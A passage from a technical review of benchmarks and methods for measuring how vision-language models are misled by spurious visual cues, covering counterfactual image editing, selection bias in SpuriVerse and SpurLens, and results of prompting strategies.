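Similarity among the pictures has the opposite effect. Ten pictures generated from the same sentence resemble each other, so a model that misreads one may misread most of them. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every picture in a group, so each group amounts to a single coin toss. A harmless cue would then produce a 100-point gap a quarter of the time with one model, and would pass about 58% of the time with three independent models. So the 34.5% is not a strict upper limit.

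Chance alone is still a poor explanation for the overall result. If none of the 194 cues had any effect, about 67 would pass at a rate of 34.5%, but 124 passed. If instead some cues are genuine and always pass, while the harmless ones pass 34.5% of the time, then about 37 of the 124 anchors would be harmless. At a pass rate of 13.2%, about 11 would be. Some harmless anchors are acceptable in averages over the whole benchmark, but they are a reason not to treat any single anchor as proven.

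The test can also miss real effects. If a cue lowered one model's accuracy from 90% to 70%, that model would reach the threshold only about 38% of the time. Some of the 70 cases that failed may therefore involve cues that do mislead models, though less strongly.

More pictures would reduce both problems. With fifty in each group, a harmless cue would pass the same threshold for a single model about 0.2% of the time at 50% accuracy. The pictures would have cost about $1,550, so the main obstacle would have been checking 19,400 of them by hand.

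The selection also probably makes the three models' scores on the cue-present pictures somewhat too low. The benchmark reuses the ten cue-present pictures that were used in selecting each case, and a case was more likely to pass if one of the models happened to do badly on them. New pictures made from the same descriptions would remove this bias.

### New scenes or edited photographs

Two pictures that Stable Diffusion generates from different sentences also differ in the people, the framing and the light. Random differences partly cancel out over ten pictures, but systematic ones remain. For example, the sentence with the cue describes one more thing, so the core feature may take up less of the picture. Stable Diffusion was also trained on captioned pictures, and may have picked up the same link between umbrellas and rain as the models under test. If it generates a duller sky whenever the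 sentence mentions an umbrella, those pictures contain weaker evidence for "sunny", and part of the drop in accuracy is not caused by a shortcut. A person checking the pictures would notice rain but might accept a slightly greyer sky.

Yang and colleagues also did not alter the original photograph. A large gap shows that the cue can mislead a model in scenes of this kind. This makes the annotators' explanation of the original error more credible, but the photograph may have been difficult for some other reason that doesn't apply to the new scenes.

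New scenes do have some advantages. They can show weather, actions and postures, which are hard to cut out of an existing photograph, and they test a cue in ten settings instead of one. They are also less likely to contain a second misleading cue. Ding and colleagues point out that removing a car's headlights may not change a model's answer, since the tyres and windshield still identify the car. Similarly, removing an umbrella from a photograph might not change the answer if somebody in it is also wearing a raincoat, so the umbrella would wrongly appear to have no influence.

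Local editing changes one region of a photograph and keeps the rest. The usual technique is inpainting, in which software fills a marked area with generated content that fits the surroundings. However, according to *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026), small flaws in inpainted images that look coherent can lead a captioning model to name the wrong object or attribute. An edited image can therefore look fine to people and still affect a model differently from an ordinary photograph.

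Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased an object from photographs, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked models whether the object was there. As a control, they also asked about an unrelated object that was absent from the same edited picture, and subtracted the second error rate from the first. The subtraction cancels errors from a model that answers "yes" to everything or has trouble with edited pictures in general, because those errors occur on both questions.

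Mohammad and Younis also checked whether the edits had fully removed the object. An object detector still found it in 20 of 100 edited pictures, perhaps because of a shadow or some other trace. When they dropped those pictures, the average measured dependence on context fell from 0.274 to 0.228, so the incomplete edits had inflated it by about a fifth. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Such traces are therefore a bigger problem for a study that reports how much a model depends on a cue than for one that only compares models.

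To measure the effect of editing itself, Mohammad and Younis made placebo edits, filling patches of background about the size of the object. These edits moved the log-odds of a "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "no") by 0.32 to 0.41, while erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8. The placebo effect is small by comparison, but they measured it on only two models, both small.

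*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a closer match between edit and control. The main edit fills in the lesion, and the control uses the same tool to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere in the tissue, leaving the lesion intact. The study also includes unedited images without lesions. A model that had learned to answer "absent" whenever it detected signs of editing would pass on the erased lesions but fail on these unedited images.

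### Replacing an object in a photograph

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) swaps one object in a photograph for another that rarely appears in such scenes, such as a person on skis for a bear on skis. The researchers started from 757 COCO photographs with labelled objects. For each object they wanted to replace, they picked a second object in the photograph that often appears with it, such as the skis, and listed the things that appear least often with that second object. Gemini chose the replacement that would fit best into the picture and wrote a description of the new scene. An inpainting model then painted the new object over the old one. The researchers discarded poor results by hand, which left 1,387 edited images.

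They describe the swap as an intervention in the sense of causal inference, written do(X = x_cf): the experimenter sets the image X to a counterfactual version x_cf, which breaks the usual link between the skis and the person. They then ask three kinds of yes-or-no question, each with its own measure:

- **Are there skis?** The skis are in both images. The contextual accuracy change (CAC) is accuracy on the original minus accuracy on the edited image.
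- **Is there a snowboard?** There is none in either image, though snowboards often appear with people. The absent-object accuracy change (AAC) is accuracy on the edited image minus accuracy on the original.
- **Is there a bear?** The counterfactual hallucination rate (CHR) is the share of edited images in which the model denies that the new object is there. The name is unusual, since the error is a failure to report something visible.

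If models use the person as a cue, then after the swap they should recognise the skis less often and falsely report a snowboard less often. The first column of results below is calculated from the published accuracies. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Misses the contextual object in the original photo | CAC | AAC | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 9.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
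| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 17.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 9.0 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 11.1 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 18.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.1 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 |

Both accuracy changes have the predicted sign in all nine models, and Xu and colleagues conclude that every model is susceptible, to varying degrees. But most of the changes are small, and another explanation fits them. A positive CAC means that a model answers "no" about the skis more often after the edit, and a positive AAC means that it answers "no" about the snowboard more often. If editing a picture makes models more likely to answer "no" about any object, both changes will be positive whether or not the person was a cue. A placebo edit, such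 as using the same tool to replace the person with a different person, would help to separate the two explanations.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting only approximates a true intervention and may damage neighbouring objects. They checked the painted region with CLIP. The average match score for the old object fell from 26.5 to 22.4, and the score for the new one rose from 20.6 to 27.5. This supports the claim that the bear has replaced the person, but it doesn't show that the skis, the subject of the CAC question, survived intact.

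The hallucination rate needs a baseline too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misses 27.3% of the inserted objects, but it also misses 30.0% of the contextual objects in unaltered photographs. Six of the nine models miss inserted objects less often than those ordinary ones. The comparison is imperfect, since an inserted object may be larger or more conspicuous than the skis, but it suggests that much of the rate comes from a general tendency to answer "no". InternVL2.5-8B provides more convincing evidence that unusual surroundings have an effect, since it misses 29.3% of inserted objects and only 11.1% of ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues also suggest that newer models may be more susceptible, but their main example is Qwen2.5-VL, whose high rate seems to come largely from its tendency to answer "no".

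### Changing only the property in question

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the other kind of counterfactual image, in which the right answer changes and the misleading feature stays. In one example, an octagonal stop sign becomes diamond-shaped but keeps its text, colours and markings. If a model still answers "octagon", it has probably relied on what it learned about stop signs rather than on the shape in the picture. The researchers made the images for experiments on prompting, but their methods for building and checking them are useful for any counterfactual test.

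The researchers used Gemini to generate or regenerate the ordinary images as well as the edited ones, so that they weren't comparing edited pictures with untouched photographs. They then reduced all the images to 512 by 512 pixels. These steps matter because editing often changes more than the intended feature. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a benchmark in which editors remove an essential part of an object, gives the example of a 450 by 450 original whose edited version measures 1,024 by 1,024. A model might respond to that difference in resolution instead of the missing part.

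Two annotators then independently answered the same multiple-choice question as the models for every picture, without knowing which answer it was meant to show. Wang and colleagues kept a picture only if both annotators chose the intended answer and found the quality acceptable. Rejected pictures had problems such as hidden or cropped objects, visible editing boundaries and legs that ran together.

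The annotators accepted 510 of 936 edited candidates (54.5%). The rate was 90.2% for the shape of traffic signs and 88.9% for colour, but 50.6% for the direction an object faces, 38.5% for the spatial relation between two objects, and only 36.4% for the number of an animal's legs. Wang and colleagues suggest that image generators also favour familiar arrangements, which would make a three-legged peacock hard to draw for much the same reason that its legs are hard for a model to count. The annotators also rejected some images for ordinary flaws in quality. Without this checking, many of the counting images would not clearly match their labels, and a model would lose points on them for answering correctly.

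This is a stricter check than the one in SpuriVerse, whose annotators knew which cue they were testing and could look at sample model answers. In the direction task, however, all the edited pictures show objects facing up or down, and all the ordinary ones show them facing front, back, left or right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score on the edited pictures could therefore mean that models find up and down difficult for any object, rather than that they expect a particular object to face a particular way.

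Checking edits by hand is slow, so Ding and colleagues have automated part of it. They use software to mark the region that an edit should affect, and accept the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside that region and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed. If an edit fails, they try once more before dropping it. On 128 edits, the results of this check matched one annotator's judgments 115 times and the other's 122 times, while the two annotators agreed with each other 111 times. That is good agreement, but the outer limit is loose, since an edit could change more than a quarter of the surrounding picture and still pass.

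Producing edits is cheap by comparison. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes a process in which a model picks one wrong option and writes an instruction for a single local edit that would make that option correct. The prompt rules out any edit that would leave two plausible answers. Editing succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, for about 643 yuan in total.

### Checks for a valid pair

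1. People who do not know the intended answer should agree on the right answer to each image, and find only one.
2. The cue should be clearly visible in one image and completely gone from the other, including its shadow or reflection.
3. The core feature should be equally easy to see in both.
4. Both images should come from the same generator or editor and have the same size and compression.
5. An edit of similar size elsewhere in the picture should leave the model's answer unchanged.
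6. There should be enough pairs to make a chance gap unlikely, and the final measurement should use different images from those that selected the cue.

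## Measuring how much models depend on misleading cues

The test with generated images shows whether one cue misleads one model. To measure how much models depend on cues in general, researchers have to average over many cues, and the result depends on how they chose the questions. That choice matters especially for SpuriVerse, because its scores are so low.

### Fifteen models on SpuriVerse

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 anchors, the 1,240 cue-present images made from them, and 1,240 ordinary questions drawn from the same benchmarks in the same proportions. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, except in the last column, which is in percentage points. They estimate chance accuracy at 40.7%.

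| Model | Anchors | Cue-present images | Ordinary questions | Ordinary minus cue-present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 | 36.3 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.1 | 45.0 | 80.7 | 35.8 |
| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5 | 36.7 | 79.4 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 29.7 | 28.6 | 71.3 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 68.4 | 40.2 |
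| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1 | 35.9 | 71.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1 | 43.3 | 78.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 25.3 | 29.9 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8 | 40.2 | 78.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 | 24.0 | 75.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 | 35.0 |

Every model scores below chance on the anchors. Most do better on the cue-present images, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the generated scenes being simpler than the original photographs. o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer, score highest on the cue-present images, at about 50%.

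These figures come from the table in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The preprint that Yang and colleagues posted in June 2025 gives different figures, including a best anchor score of 37.9%. The text of the NeurIPS version also doesn't match its table on which model leads. Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B are described as leading in one passage, and Qwen-VL-Max in another.

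Small differences between models in this table are unreliable. Llama-3.2-11B's score on the anchors fell from 37.9% in the preprint to 25.3% in the later version. That 12.6-point drop is far larger than the 0.8-point spread reported with the newer score. With only 124 questions, a score of 35% also has a standard error of about 4 points, so the best model's result is compatible with chance. The researchers ran the open models with each weight compressed to 4 bits, which may have lowered those models' accuracy.

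### How the choice of questions lowers the scores

GPT-4o's score of 17.3% on the anchors is almost no evidence of its ability, because every anchor is a question it had already answered incorrectly. If it always gave the same answer to the same question, it would have scored zero. The prompt was the same both times, so the correct answers presumably come from variation between runs. GPT-4o ranks last of the 15 models on the anchors but third on the cue-present images.

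The selection affects the other 14 models less directly. A model that gets 80% of benchmark questions right, and whose errors are unrelated to GPT-4o's, would also get about 80% of GPT-4o's failures right. The 14 models actually scored between 19% and 35%, which suggests that models tend to fail on the same questions. Blurred photographs or obscure questions could explain shared failures, but not scores well below chance. A misleading cue or a mistake in the answer key could explain those.

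The annotators also kept a question only if they could see why the wrong option was tempting. Scores fall below chance partly because of how the questions were selected. The anchors leave out every picture in which a cue was present and GPT-4o answered correctly anyway, so a score of 35% does not mean that a model fails on two thirds of the pictures that contain a misleading cue.

The cue-present images have a milder problem because they reuse the filter's pictures, as described earlier. Between ordinary questions and cue-present images, scores drop by an average of 39.1 points both for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max and for the other twelve models. This suggests that the reuse did not lower those three models' scores more than the others'. The filter may still have lowered every model's scores, if the same pictures are difficult for all of them.

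A larger problem is that the ordinary questions are a poor control. Yang and colleagues conclude from the drop that the cue makes the cue-present images difficult, but the ordinary questions also come with photographs instead of generated pictures. GPT-4o answers most of the ordinary questions correctly, whereas each cue-present image reuses a question that GPT-4o had failed. The cue-free images would be the right control because they share the question and the image generator with the cue-present ones, but the published table has no column for them. If GPT-4o scored, hypothetically, 70% on the cue-free images, the cue would account for about 23 of the 35 points in its drop, and harder questions or unusual pictures would account for the rest.

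### Comparisons that are still informative

Models not used in the selection can still be compared with each other on the cue-present images. o4-mini leads GPT-4o-mini by 8 points on ordinary questions and by more than 26 on the cue-present images. Two models with fairly similar scores on a standard benchmark can thus differ greatly on questions with a tempting wrong answer. However, the table cannot show how much of that difference comes from the cue and how much from a general weakness on hard questions.

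It is safer to compare a model's scores on the same questions before and after a prompt change or further training, because the selection affects both scores. The exception is GPT-4o on the anchors, where its first score is low by construction and almost anything that changes its answers will raise it. A model that starts at 25% could also reach about 41% by ignoring the picture and guessing, so only improvement beyond that level is good evidence that it has begun to use the core feature.

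Yang and colleagues also compared the accuracy of some of the models across categories of cue. Accuracy was above 50% for visual resemblance and spatial relationships, and below 50% for the other four categories. These four include co-occurring objects and contextual cues, which best fit the definition of a misleading cue. So the doubtful cases, such as the mannequin that looks like a person, do not explain the low scores.

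### Recognition and hallucination

SpurLens separately measures two ways a cue can cause an error, without selecting questions based on wrong answers. Hosseini and colleagues ask models only whether an object is in the picture. Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" answers when the object is there, and hallucination rate (HR) is the share when it is not. Each has its own spurious gap, which is the rate with the cue minus the rate without it.

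A model that did not depend on the cue would have gaps near zero, provided that the two sets of photographs were otherwise alike. Llama-3.2 showed both effects with fire hydrants. It recognised hydrants less often away from streets, and when the picture contained no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures such as indoor scenes.

For each object, the researchers kept the cue with the largest gap for the model under test, then averaged over objects. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of "yes" answers with the cue, followed by the percentage without it. The ImageNet figures cover 100 classes.

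| Model | PA, COCO | PA, ImageNet | HR, COCO | HR, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3 / 80.1 | 98.4 / 91.7 | 13.5 / 1.8 | 12.1 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 / 86.4 | 97.0 / 83.3 | 6.8 / 0.3 | 18.8 / 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 / 80.0 | 90.6 / 72.9 | 18.1 / 3.8 | 9.0 / 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 77.3 | 21.8 / 2.7 | 18.4 / 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 / 67.6 | 95.7 / 83.8 | 11.2 / 1.4 | 5.2 / 0.2 |

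GPT-4o-mini has the largest recognition gap. On COCO, it recognised 88.0% of objects in photographs with the cue and 67.6% in photographs without it. Qwen3.5, the newest model in the study (released in February 2026), reported absent objects in 18.8% of ImageNet pictures with the cue and 1.9% of those without it.

Hosseini and colleagues often report hallucination as the ratio of the rate with the misleading cue to the rate without it, such as a 26-fold increase for GPT-4o-mini on ImageNet. These ratios are large because the rates without the cue are close to zero. If GPT-4o-mini's rate without the cue had been 0.4% instead of 0.2%, the increase would have been only 13-fold, but the difference between the two rates would still have been about 5 percentage points. That difference better indicates how often a user would see the error.

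### How much of the gap is due to selection

To check how much keeping the largest gap inflates the results, Hosseini and colleagues measured the gap that chance alone would produce. For each object, they shuffled the photographs 16 times, calculated the gap between the two ends each time, and kept the largest. They repeated this procedure 16 times and averaged the results.

For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, the gap was 20.4 points for the SpurLens cues and 10.6 for random orderings. These figures roughly bound the true gap of the strongest cue. It should be at most 20.4 points, because selection can only increase the measured gap on average. It should be at least 20.4 − 10.6 = 9.8 points, because selection should add no more than it produces from pure noise. The lower bound assumes that the real rankings are about as noisy and as numerous as the random ones.

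After the same calculation, much less of the gap remains in some other results. Qwen2-VL's recognition gap on ImageNet was 6.7 points, and random orderings produced a gap of 5.0. On HardImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with strong cues, the gaps were 5.9 and 5.3, so nearly all of the model's gap there could come from selection.

The researchers also measured hallucination using cues they had not chosen themselves. These came from Spurious ImageNet, an existing collection with 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph contains something that misleads image classifiers about the class, but not the object itself. Qwen2-VL reported the missing object in 9.5% of these photographs and 1.1% of random ones. GPT-4o-mini did so in 3.2% and 0.3%, respectively. These gaps are smaller than those for the cues chosen by SpurLens, but they are stronger evidence that cues cause hallucination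 because they cannot come from picking the worst cue for each model.

Hosseini and colleagues warn against using SpurLens results to compare models directly, because SpurLens picks a different set of cues for each model. Even if direct comparison were valid, the table would not show that Qwen3.5 is better or worse overall than the older Qwen2-VL, because its gaps are smaller on COCO but larger on ImageNet.

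### Deleting the object from the input

The photographs at the two ends of a SpurLens ranking may also differ in how large or well lit the object is. To remove this difference, Hosseini and colleagues used the object outlines in HardImageNet and COCO to drop the patches covering the object before the vision encoder processed them. They then asked the models whether the object was in the picture. The object's size and lighting could no longer affect recognition, although larger objects still left more patches missing.

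As a check on the method, Qwen2-VL was shown a photograph from which a howler monkey had been deleted and asked whether anything was wrong with the image. It described an ordinary scene of branches and leaves. When the monkey was painted black instead, the model flagged a floating silhouette.

After the object was deleted, Qwen2-VL still reported it in 50.2% of the HardImageNet pictures that ranked highest for the cue and in 37.2% of those that ranked lowest. On COCO the rates were 35.3% and 15.1%. Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-1.6 showed the same pattern. These gaps support the view that surroundings lead models to report absent objects. The overall rates are harder to interpret because they are many times higher than on ordinary photographs without the object. Hosseini and colleagues suspect this is because models handle pictures with missing patches badly. Qwen2-VL even answered "yes" for 6.6% of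 completely black images, which contain no cue.

The researchers also tested whether the vision encoder alone depends on the cues. They averaged the vectors that Qwen2-VL's encoder produced for each HardImageNet photograph and trained a simple classifier on the averages. The classifier did better on photographs with strong cues, by about 8 points on average in one comparison. But the size of this gap for each object correlated only weakly with the object's gap in the full model (0.25). The classifier could also have learned a shortcut from its own training photographs, in which objects and cues appear together. The experiment shows that the cue is easy to read from the encoder's output, but not whether the encoder or the language model causes the errors.

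### Choosing a description in a quiz

*MM-SpuBench* covers more types of cue, but its published scores include no models released after 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for four of the nine types. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Overall | Background | Co-occurring objects | Relative size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.9 | 83.6 | 85.3 | 67.6 | 73.4 |
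| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 80.6 | 83.9 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.2 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 74.7 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 50.3 | 54.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32.6 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 34.6 | 32.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 22.6 | 22.5 | 21.2 | 26.8 | 23.8 |

GPT-4o gets 78.0% on this benchmark and 17.3% on the SpuriVerse anchors. The scores differ because this benchmark started from CLIP's errors, while SpuriVerse started from GPT-4o's own. This benchmark may also favour GPT-4V, the top scorer, because GPT-4V wrote the questions.

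InstructBLIP's 22.6% accuracy is close to chance, so it is weak evidence that the model relies on misleading cues. A model that did not understand the questions would score the same. The LLaVA-1.6 results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the questions' wording. These models use the same vision encoder, but accuracy rises from 32.6% with a 7-billion-parameter language model to 50.1% with 13 billion and 74.7% with 34 billion. The questions use roundabout phrases, such as "a footwear object" for a boot, which a small language model may fail to connect with the object.

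The top four models in the table do well on backgrounds and co-occurring objects, where the cue is clearly separate from the object. They do worst on relative size, for example when a toy car photographed from close up looks like a real one. These errors resemble ordinary misperception more than reliance on a cue.

Yang and colleagues object that, in the quiz format, a model may pick a spurious description even after recognising the object correctly. Conversely, a model that picks "a footwear object" from four descriptions might still use the bathroom as a cue when asked an ordinary question about the room. The scores therefore do not measure how often models make shortcut errors.

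### Larger and newer models

SpuriVerse provides little evidence that larger models depend less on misleading cues. Llama-3.2-90B scores 6 to 7 points higher than Llama-3.2-11B on all three sets of questions, so the drop from ordinary questions to cue-present images is almost the same for both. The drop is also nearly the same for the 32B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The Llama comparison is fragile, though, because in the preprint the smaller model outscored the larger one on anchors and cue-present images.

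*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares 194 CLIP-type models, which do not answer questions. When only model size varied, larger models gained 2.6% on ImageNet on average but lost 4.2% on the worst group in UrbanCars, a set of pictures of city and country cars with misleading backgrounds and objects. The choice of training data mattered more. Models trained on carefully selected data did up to 25% better on the worst group than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. These results may not carry over to question-answering models built on such encoders, because further training on questions and answers may change how they use the encoder's output.

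There seem to be no published results on SpuriVerse, SpurLens or *MM-SpuBench* for the leading models of late 2026. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests GPT-5 on counterfactual images, but the test seems to concern priors more than misleading cues. GPT-5 answered 26.7% of the counting questions correctly when given the original and altered pictures together, about 12 points more than with the altered picture alone.

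Broader tests show that the newest models still get some easy visual questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with images and some with text only. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and four related versions of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistency score, 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

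Scattered errors alone would produce much of the fall from 97% to 86%, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 88.5% of the time. Also, none of the top five models got all four versions wrong in any group of related questions, as would happen if a cue were present in all four and misled the model every time.

But this is weak evidence that the best models have stopped relying on cues, because the exam does not isolate the effect of cues from other causes of error. A model might miscount the mugs because it associates hot drinks with steam, or because it loses track of which mugs it has counted. Selection also affects the results, since Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once.

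*HumanSightBench* (2026) selects its questions differently, and establishes independently of model performance that people can answer them. Current models still show consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 visual questions, though these too may have causes other than misleading cues.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models into eleven causes. It attributes 53% of the failures to visual perception, 41% to inferring what the picture does not show, and 5% to reasoning. None of the eleven causes is a misleading cue, so if a model had answered "rainy" because of an umbrella, the error would have had to be counted under another cause. The closest in name is "missed cue", which the benchmark groups with failures to infer something unseen.

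## Correcting the errors without training the model

A model may answer "rainy" for a sunny scene with an umbrella because its image encoder failed to detect the sunlight. Rewording the question won't help then, because the language model receives no evidence of sun. But the encoder may also have passed on clear evidence of sunlight, and the language model may have given more weight to the umbrella. In that case, an instruction or a few solved examples could be enough to correct the answer. Testing different prompts therefore provides evidence about where the fault lies, even when it corrects few errors.

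### A warning in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before each question. They usually told the model to reply with only a letter. In one alternative, they asked it to think step by step before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. In the other, they warned it that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and asked it to describe those features and then answer without using them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

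| Model | Prompt | Anchors | Cue-present images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Usual | 16.1 | 42.9 | 80.5 |
| | Step by step | 25.0 | 48.4 | 77.7 |
| | Warning | 41.9 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | Usual | 35.5 | 29.8 | 69.6 |
| | Step by step | 33.1 | 38.2 | 70.5 |
| | Warning | 50.0 | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Usual | 37.9 | 41.8 | 70.2 |
| | Step by step | 37.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
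| | Warning | 51.6 | 56.9 | 72.2 |

The warning raised accuracy by 14 to 26 points on the anchors and by 15 to 23 points on the cue-present images. Step-by-step reasoning helped much less, adding 5 to 8 points on the cue-present images and improving only GPT-4o on the anchors.

GPT-4o's rise from 16.1% to 41.9% is the largest in the table but the weakest evidence, since the anchors come from its own errors and 41.9% is about what guessing would score. On the cue-present images, which are a better test, all three models scored between 52% and 58% with the warning, well above the chance level of 40.7%.

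With the warning, accuracy on ordinary questions changed by less than 2 points in each model, which suggests that the models used the warning selectively. If they had simply rejected whichever option first seemed likely, accuracy would have fallen sharply, because that option is usually right on ordinary questions.

Changes of a few points in this table mean little, because scores with the usual prompt varied by more than that between this test and the main evaluation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.2% on ordinary questions here and 77.9% there, and Llama-3.2-11B scored 35.5% on the anchors here and 25.3% there. The step-by-step prompt may also have been at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues limited most models to 300 tokens per answer, which could cut off a long chain of reasoning before the model gave its answer letter.

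The comparison also leaves out images without the cue. The warning may have reduced the models' dependence on the cue, or it may have helped them with difficult questions in general. Separating these explanations requires measuring the performance gap between images with and without the cue.

### Five strategies that left a gap

Hosseini and colleagues made that measurement on three open models, using HardImageNet for recognition and Spurious ImageNet for hallucination. They tried five strategies, including telling the model which cue misled it most. The table shows the spurious gap in percentage points, calculated from the published rates. Each cell lists the recognition gap first and the hallucination gap second.

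| Strategy | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 / 8.3 | 10.4 / 8.8 | 6.2 / 10.4 |
| Majority vote over several wordings | 6.1 / 7.6 | 9.8 / 6.0 | 6.0 / 9.1 |
| Instruction to focus on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds | 8.2 / 15.6 | 8.6 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 18.8 |
| Describe the picture first | 12.9 / 3.6 | 10.8 / 4.5 | 17.3 / 4.8 |
| List of possible cues | 10.6 / 5.0 | 10.1 / 3.8 | 13.6 / 9.5 |
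| Name of the strongest cue | 8.1 / 4.0 | 9.6 / 8.3 | 6.9 / 8.1 |

No strategy closed either gap. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot remove the models' underlying reliance on cues. The recognition results support this conclusion, since the best strategy reduced that gap only from 10.4 to 8.6 points. Even telling the model the strongest cue made little difference to recognition. An ordinary user would not know that cue, which the researchers had found by analysing the same photographs.

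The hallucination results only partly support that conclusion. Asking the models to describe the picture before answering roughly halved the hallucination gap in all three, but it also made two of them much worse at recognising objects without the usual cue. LLaVA-1.6 recognised 85.2% of those objects with the plain question and 72.0% after describing the picture. Perhaps its descriptions left out small objects, and it then based its answers on the descriptions.

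The instruction to avoid misleading backgrounds most closely matches Yang and colleagues' warning, but it increased hallucination. With this instruction, LLaVA-1.6 reported absent objects in 24.6% of the photographs with a cue, up from 12.5%. It also recognised more of the objects that were present, with or without a cue. So the instruction seems to have made this model more likely to answer "yes", while the request for a description made it more likely to answer "no". Either change reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

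### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Llama-3.2-11B. In one, a warning raised its accuracy on the cue-present images by 23 points, but in the other, a similar instruction barely changed its recognition gap, so the choice of models cannot explain why the results differ.

The form of the question probably explains some of it. In multiple choice, a model that becomes less likely to answer "rainy" can still choose "sunny", which the picture supports. In a yes-or-no question about a fire hydrant, giving less weight to the street can only push the model toward "no", which is right when the hydrant is missing and wrong when it is there.

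The two studies also differ in how much room the models had to improve. The models did badly on SpuriVerse, whereas Qwen2-VL already recognised 91.9% of the HardImageNet objects without their cue. The few it missed may be small, dark or partly hidden. A street helps a model identify a hydrant that is hard to see, and a warning about streets does not make the hydrant clearer. In many SpuriVerse pictures, the core feature is easy to see but the cue competes with it. If this explanation is right, a warning helps when the model has good evidence but gives it too little weight. Neither study tested this directly.

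### Whether the encoder loses the evidence

Hosseini and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the vision encoder, because classifiers they trained on its output alone had an average recognition gap of about 6 points, close to that of the full Qwen2-VL. They infer that a remedy acting only through language cannot be enough.

But neither this gap nor their test with deleted objects shows that the encoder loses the evidence for an object that is in the picture. A more direct approach is to check whether a classifier can find the right answer in the encoder's output for pictures that the full model gets wrong.

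Vo and colleagues did this with their pictures of animals, in the study that added a fifth leg to dogs. *CounterCount* pairs ordinary pictures with edited ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. Both studies test priors more than image cues, but they are informative here because they examine how a strong expectation can override what is in a picture. It is not known whether one image cue, such as an umbrella, overrides another, such as the sky, in the same way.

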